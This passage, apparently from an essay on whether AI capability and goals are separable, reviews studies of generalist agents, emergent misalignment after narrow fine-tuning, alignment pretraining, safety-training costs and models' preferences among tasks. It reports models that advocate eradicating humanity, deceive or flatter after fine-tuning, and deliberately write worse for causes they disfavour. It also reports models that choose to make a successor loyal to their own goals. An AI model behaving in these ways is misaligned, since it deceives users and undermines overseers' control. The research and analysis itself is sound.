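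The order of training matters too. *SEAgent* (2025) trained agents to operate computer programs. An agent trained on all the programs from the start did worse than specialists. The researchers then trained specialists first, taught a single model to imitate their successes, and gave that model further practice on all the programs. It outperformed the specialists, so one network could hold all the skills, although this method took more training in total.

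Training on many tasks can also improve performance on tasks outside the training set. In experiments by Korniak and colleagues, robots that practised a single task got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more training tasks, the best methods raised success by up to 39 percentage points on unfamiliar objects and by up to 58 points on familiar objects in new rooms. The gains were uneven, and the method with the best overall results made the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles. In a second set of tests, where the tasks had less in common, further practice caused forgetting and brought no such gains.

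Forgetting can affect an agent's older abilities as well. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind trained a small version of the language model Gemini to follow instructions in video games. The original model succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the game tasks, and after training it came close to experienced human players in the games it had practised. But its test scores fell by 8 per cent in coding, 15 per cent in mathematics and 20 per cent in science, although the team had mixed ordinary training data with the games to preserve these abilities. The team describes the losses as minor. The study included no agents trained on a single game, so it doesn't show whether playing many games made the agent worse at any one of them.

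Such figures cannot be compared directly with Yudkowsky's 95 per cent, because a test score does not measure efficiency. Suppose a robot has to double its practice to raise its success rate from 90 to 92 per cent. If another robot reaches 92 per cent without the extra practice, the first is only half as efficient. Early in training, when success rates rise quickly, the same two-point gap might reflect a difference in efficiency of a few per cent.

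### Steady averages and unsteady goals

Average performance over many goals can also hide how an agent does on each one. Åström and colleagues compared agents that choose their own goals, without any external reward, with ordinary agents trained on the reward. The goal-choosing agents found the best route sooner in a grid world with a cliff, but took two to three times as long to reach a similar level on a slippery frozen lake. During training on the lake, their average success across goals rose and became fairly steady, but their success at individual goals swung widely.

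The same swings appeared in a third world, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Slipping might explain them on the lake, where chance affects every attempt, but nothing in the valley world is random. Åström and colleagues suspect that the agent there was forgetting some goals as it practised others, or that its training was unstable in some other way. It reached the harder of two hilltops sooner than the ordinary agent did, but could not do so consistently. The experiments were small, with four or eight runs per method.

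If the goal an agent serves worst changes from week to week, testing it on a single day could wrongly suggest that one goal is unusually hard for it to serve. Efficiency loss would instead make the same goals lag in run after run. To tell the two apart, researchers have to report results for each goal over time, but many report only an average.

### Which agents the strong thesis compares

The strong thesis compares an agent that has a goal as its final goal with one that pursues the same goal for pay. A specialist in fetching cups is closer to the first agent, while a generalist that fetches a cup because somebody asked is closer to the second. The thesis therefore predicts that, for any tractable goal, some specialist can do at least as well as the generalist. The specialists' large lead in *UniDex-ViTac* is consistent with that prediction. It is harder to reconcile with the results of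 Nauman and colleagues, who trained a generalist that outperformed specialists at their own tasks.

Defenders can answer that an agent with one goal could have been trained on many. Designers could train a robot on everything and then fix its input at "cup". Further training may even make it better at fetching cups than the generalist was. When the TRI LBM Team gave its generalist extra training on one task, the result was usually as good as or better than a specialist trained from scratch. On new tasks in simulation, it matched the specialist with less than 30 per cent of the data. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, 15 per cent of the data was enough to beat the specialist. The broad training takes a lot of resources, but designers would need the same amount whichever goal they chose afterwards.

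The gap between generalists and specialists can mislead in both directions, as these invented success rates for two equally difficult goals show.

| What causes the difference | Cup specialist, cups | Sock specialist, socks | Generalist, cups | Generalist, socks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility is expensive | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Socks are a bad final goal | 95% | 75% | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, the generalist scores 25 points lower than the specialists, but this doesn't count against the strong thesis because both specialists do equally well. In the second row, the generalist does better on average, but the robot that wants socks for their own sake does worse than the one that fetches them on request. If no better design exists for the robot that wants socks, the strong thesis is false.

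### A direct test

A better experiment would compare agents whose final goals differ in kind, such as fetching cups and keeping people out of the kitchen. Researchers could match the goals for outward difficulty by measuring how much computation a planner with a perfect world model needs to achieve each one. Fetching the left-hand cup and fetching the right-hand cup would be perfectly matched, but neither side of the dispute expects a difference between them.

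For each goal, the researchers would train two agents with the same network and the same broad early experience. One would have the goal as its final goal. The other would pursue it only as a means to something else, such as battery charge that it received whenever it achieved the goal. To check this difference, the researchers could stop supplying the charge. The second agent should stop pursuing cups once it learns that they no longer bring charge, while the first should continue. Both agents would also need some control over their own goals, as in the experiment with the dial, so that the results reflect any performance lost by keeping to a goal.

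The researchers would then measure how much computation each agent needs to reach the same success rate. If the paid agent needs 95 units and the other agent needs 100, the other agent is 95 per cent as efficient. Repeating this with larger networks would show which of the two standards the thesis meets. The figures below are again invented.

| Efficiency in a small network | In a medium network | In a large network | Yudkowsky's standard | Christiano's standard |
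|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 98% | Met in the large network | Within reach if the trend continues |
| 96% | 96% | 96% | Met throughout | Not met |
| 96% | 90% | 80% | Not met in larger networks | Not met |

One goal with results like those in the bottom row would not disprove the strong thesis, because the thesis requires only one good design for each goal and the researchers might have picked a bad one. Efficiency loss would become the better explanation if other designs also performed poorly on that goal but performed well on equally hard goals.

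## What instruction-following language models add

Language models allow a rough version of the test proposed above, because researchers have repeatedly changed what a model pursues and then given it the same exams as before.

A language model is a network that developers first train to predict text in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, to do what users ask.

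### An instruction as a goal input

The robot's policy π(a | s, g) can also describe a language model with little change. The instruction is g, the rest of the text so far is s, and the action a is the next piece of text the model writes. The model uses the same parameters for every instruction.

Instruction-following language models differ from the earlier agents mainly in the format of g, which is now a written instruction. LEO has a fixed list of goals and a forward-backward agent has a code of fixed length, but an instruction can be any length and can combine familiar words into a goal that nobody has set before. The same model can write a eulogy, translate a contract and repair a program, which makes language models the broadest case of goal-conditioned generality so far.

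The breadth comes largely from pretraining. To predict the next line of a begging letter or a plan for a siege, a network has to learn what the writer wanted and how such a writer would try to get it. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter concludes that these models have a limited type of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training text, roughly any goal a person might have. The commenter thinks this is most true before developers reward a model for results, and guesses that some of it survives that training. Another commenter expects the later training to matter more, so that a model trained to chat would readily adopt friendly goals and an agent trained on long games would readily seek power.

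The claim covers a distribution of goals that includes far more than a shelf of cups, though what happens outside that distribution is still uncertain. Even within it, an instruction can fail to set the goal. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes tests in which researchers prompted models to favour or oppose particular values at graded strengths. The models refused more often as the prompts became more negative. Claude-4 and Phi-4 barely changed their responses when told to oppose benevolence or universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone. Claude-4 often refused these requests, but Phi-4 was among the models that refused least, so it accepted the instruction without following it. Many people have written against benevolence, so opposing it is a plausible goal under the training text. Later training had presumably stopped the instruction from setting that goal.

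*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes a way to measure such imbalances. The researchers tell a coding agent to put one value, such as privacy, above another, such as usefulness, and add comments to the code that encourage the opposite. Then they swap the two values. An agent that is bad at following instructions should drift about equally in both directions, while an agent that prefers one value should drift more toward that value.

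### Values written into the instructions

The easiest way to change a model's goals is to write new ones into its instructions. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) did this in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, using an agent based on Claude Opus 5. The agent improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each, and it read a short statement of values at the start of each session. The study used four statements, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. One control group got no values, and another got irrelevant text of similar length. Each group did ten runs on each of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048.

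Liang and colleagues compare two groups by taking the chance that a run from the first outscores a run from the second, then subtracting the chance that it scores lower. On this measure, over all six tasks, agents told to value openness to change got +0.38 against agents given no values, which means they won 69 per cent of the pairings if there were no ties. Agents told to value conservation, meaning caution and tradition, got −0.27. The irrelevant text made almost no difference. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run outscored every conservation run.

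The statements are mostly advice about method, so this result may not be efficiency loss, even though one end made the agent worse than another did. The statement for openness told the agent to "prefer the bold transformation", and the agents were told to choose whichever change most advanced their values. A cautious agent that made small, safe changes was therefore acting on its values, but it was not scored on that. The effects also varied between tasks. Agents told to value self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature) did better than the control at packing circles (+0.56) and much worse at 2048 (−0.88). If the end itself made agents less capable, it should not help them on a different task.

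*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that prompts that made agents disagreeable greatly changed how they communicated with their teammates, but did not significantly lower the judged quality of their code for any of four models. This is weak evidence that skill survives a change of character, because average quality was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every condition, which left little room for it to fall.

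### Changing values by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so the new disposition no longer depends on an instruction. It can also affect behavior outside the training task. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned only on insecure computer code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment.

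The question for the strong thesis is whether such a model also becomes less capable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, using only questions from outside the subject of the training data. They express each change as a share of the room that was left for it:

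shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 20 per cent of its answers before and 60 per cent after, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Domingues and colleagues measured capability by averaging scores on three tests, covering science, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They also had other models judge whether each free-form answer was coherent. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

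| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

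The last row is not evidence for separability, because that model kept its values as well as its skill. The fine-tuning method may have left most of its unusual architecture untouched. Of the six models whose values changed substantially, four stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. The two Gemma-3 models' values shifted by the same amount, yet one model lost 5.9 points of capability and the other gained 1.3, so the change in values alone does not explain the loss.

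The coherence results fit the thesis less well. The share of coherent answers fell by 11 to 27 points in all six of those models, even where their test scores held up. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning, and point out that Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in coherence with only a moderate shift in behaviour. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers. Comparing the coherence of the two sets of models would help show whether the drop came from the fine-tuning itself or from the content of the bad answers. If it came from the content, a critic could start to argue that bad ends make a model muddled.

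### Values that move together

Fine-tuning rarely changes only one value. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, training on bad mathematics shifted deception by 0.31, and training on insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three versions of a model, trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport. When asked 168 questions about other subjects, each version gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time.

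Pretraining seems to determine much of where the change spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these recordings how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning, even when the recordings came from the model that had only been pretrained. They also varied the learning schedule, but did not find a good one that taught the narrow task equally well without causing broader misalignment.

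That failure bears on the strong form of the thesis. A model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise decent has a tractable set of goals, since someone paid to behave that way could do it. If such a model takes more training or more parameters than one that is bad throughout, the difficulty of giving bad advice doesn't explain the difference, so the difference counts against the thesis under Yudkowsky's condition. Domingues and colleagues note that existing remedies reduce the spread without eliminating it. But these are all attempts to redirect one kind of network after pretraining, and another design might not need the extra training or parameters.

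There is also evidence that a model can use the same machinery to pursue opposite goals. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to predict which of two tasks it will choose. The formula normally gives harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but it gives them higher scores when the model plays an evil character. So the model seems to rank its options in one place, and a change of character changes the ranking without a separate mechanism. This resembles Millidge's planner with a new reward function, although the formula does not show how much of the rest of the model stays the same.

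### Different values from pretraining onwards

In all the fine-tuning experiments, one set of values replaced another after the model had acquired its skills. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the values while the skills were forming. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per model, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the text was artificial documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

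The researchers then described high-stakes situations and had each model choose between two actions for an AI assistant. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

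| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Teaching good behaviour in this way reduced average performance on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points. The difference in values persisted after all four models received the same further training. When they were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

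This experiment comes closest to testing the design-time claim, since the models had different leanings from the beginning and ended up similarly capable. But the test is one-sided, because the documents about bad behaviour hardly changed the model's choices, so there is no thoroughly bad model to compare with the good one. Also, picking one of two written options shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which is different from pursuing an end over many steps.

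### What safety training costs

Developers routinely fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and several groups have measured how this affects reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the cost, known as the safety tax, by comparing reasoning performance J before and after the training:

safety tax = J(before) − J(after), if performance falls, and otherwise zero

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. They did this with two datasets: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed passage of thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which has long passages of thought. The reasoning figures below are average percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and one advanced science test.

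| Version of the model | Reasoning | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to reason | 41 | 17 |
| After training to reason | 63 | 60 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32 | 1 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56 | 31 |

With DirectRefusal, the model's score fell by 31 points, more than it had gained from learning to reason. The short passage of thought is a more likely cause than the safe ends, since five rounds of training on it may have taught the model to think briefly about everything. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points. For another model, DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered the science test score by only 1 point. Its examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training data close to a model's own style does less damage.

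Later work supports this suggestion. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that rewrites safety examples to resemble the model's own output. This improved average reasoning accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 30.2 per cent with the DirectRefusal dataset and by 21.2 per cent with another, while keeping the gain in safety. Reasoning declined more when the data differed more from what the model would have written.

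*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares methods of training a model towards the same behaviour. When researchers trained the model gpt-oss-20b not to flatter users, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three capability tests by between 15 and 35 points. A method in which the model learns from its own current answers kept its scores within about 7 points of the originals. One method of training the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety rules, reduced its accuracy to below 10% on all three tests.

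The tax therefore includes both the loss caused by the new end itself and the loss caused by a clumsy way of teaching it. The strong thesis concerns only the first. Unless the training also brings some unrelated benefit, the loss caused by the end is no larger than the smallest tax that any method achieves. For not flattering users, that upper limit is about 7 points for this model, and a better method would lower it.

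But a low tax may also mean that the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The training that lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 1 point reduced its harmful answers only from 51 to 42 per cent, whereas DirectRefusal lowered its score by 15 points and reduced harmful answers to 6 per cent. A fair comparison has to hold the amount of safety fixed.

Another pattern in these results is at most weak evidence for convergence. Training to reason made s1.1-32B much more likely to answer harmful questions, and among the three reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested, those that did better on the science test were also more harmful. This might happen if greater capability pulled every model towards the same conduct. But three models are very few, all three came from the same base model, and their reasoning training probably just weakened their earlier tendency to refuse. Answering a dangerous question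 is also a poor indicator of a final goal, since a perfectly obedient model would do the same.

Developers could measure the full loss of helpfulness from safety training by testing the model they release alongside a version trained only to be helpful. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, between a model trained to refuse unsafe requests and one trained to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The second was at least as safe, and human reviewers found it more helpful. This is another case where the training method matters, but the comparison doesn't measure the full loss because both models had safety training.

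### Work for causes that a model disfavours

A model may also perform worse because a task's purpose conflicts with its preferences. This makes it important to distinguish between refusing a task, doing it badly, and being unable to do it well.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, first measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about short texts and told them that correct answers would win money for one of the recipients. To keep refusals out of the results, they made each reply begin with a statement of willingness to help and retried when the model still refused. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to a recipient they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the clearest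 effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

Refusals followed preferences much more closely, at least when the models were asked for advice on donations. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference in longer tasks that required using a computer, but these tests were too small to detect a slight effect.

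Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a larger effect in writing tasks. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. In some versions, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if its entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the cause. The figures show how often the entry written under the first condition won, excluding ties.

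| Comparison | First entry won |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea for great effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before making the last comparison, so the models wrote worse for harmful causes even when they agreed to write. The effect was strongest for grant abstracts, where the entry for the harmful cause won only 29.9 per cent of the time. The drop in quality is unlikely to reflect lost ability. The plea for effort improved the work so reliably that the models must ordinarily write below their best, so quality can fall while ability stays the same. Adding the plea to the harmful version would be a simple way to test this explanation.

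This result limits run-time orthogonality, because the goal input no longer fully controls the skill. It does not count against the strong thesis, because the model was only told to serve the harmful cause and does not have it as a final goal.

The first row of the table matters more for the aliens' offer, which assumes a worker who responds to payment. These models rank outcomes consistently, but the prospect of a favoured outcome did not make them work better. Zhou and Ackerman found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the models' writing. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that promising $1,000 to models of the GPT-4o generation made them report more motivation but did not reliably improve their work, although telling them that a task was meaningless made their work worse. If a promised reward does not motivate a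 model, researchers can't easily use that model as the paid agent in a comparison with one that has the goal as its own.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, for example by choosing shorter tasks when the work was something like alphabetising. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which the training objectives do not explain. If this trend continues, instructions may have less control over capable models than over weak ones. The trend would support convergence only if different models' preferences also became more alike, which they need not do as they become stronger.

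### What the preserved scores support

Llama-3.3-70B shifted a long way towards deception and abuse, but its score fell by less than 2 points. Results like this count most clearly against the popular idea that competence and decency go together. If understanding the world well made a model good, making it bad should have required damaging its understanding. At least at this level of capability, a model can behave much worse while knowing almost as much as before.

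Test scores are weaker evidence that the altered model can use its skill for its new ends. A mathematics test asks it to solve equations on request, the same task the original model performed, so the test does not measure how well it deceives. Skilful deception takes planning and a consistent story, and a model whose answers have become less coherent may be worse at it than its mathematics score suggests. A better measure would be how often the altered model's bad advice fools a careful reader, compared with bad advice the original model writes when instructed to.

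Every model here learned most of what it knows from human writing, so human purposes influenced how its skill formed. This is a smaller problem than it first appears, because knowledge learned for one purpose can later serve another. But shared pretraining does mean that the eight models are not eight independent trials. If human writing ties some skills to some ends, all eight will have learned the same ties.

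Each altered model modestly supports the weak thesis, to the extent that its new disposition amounts to a goal at all. The wide range of instructions that one model can follow is similar evidence, because it shows which goals are reachable but not how much extra difficulty or lost capability each one involves. Only comparisons of that difficulty or loss bear on the strong thesis: capability before and after fine-tuning, the smallest safety tax, the four models with different pretraining, and the difficulty of changing one value without the others. The first three are compatible with no loss of capability, but also with a loss of several points. The last suggests that some combinations of values are harder to produce in present networks.

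All of these comparisons involve goals that people already have or write about. The training text includes many swindlers, flatterers, careless doctors and murderous machines, as well as honest assistants. According to the commenter on Millidge's essay, these are the goals that a language model should be able to pursue well. Someone who believes that intelligence can serve any human goal, but not a goal like counting grains of sand, would have predicted the same scores.
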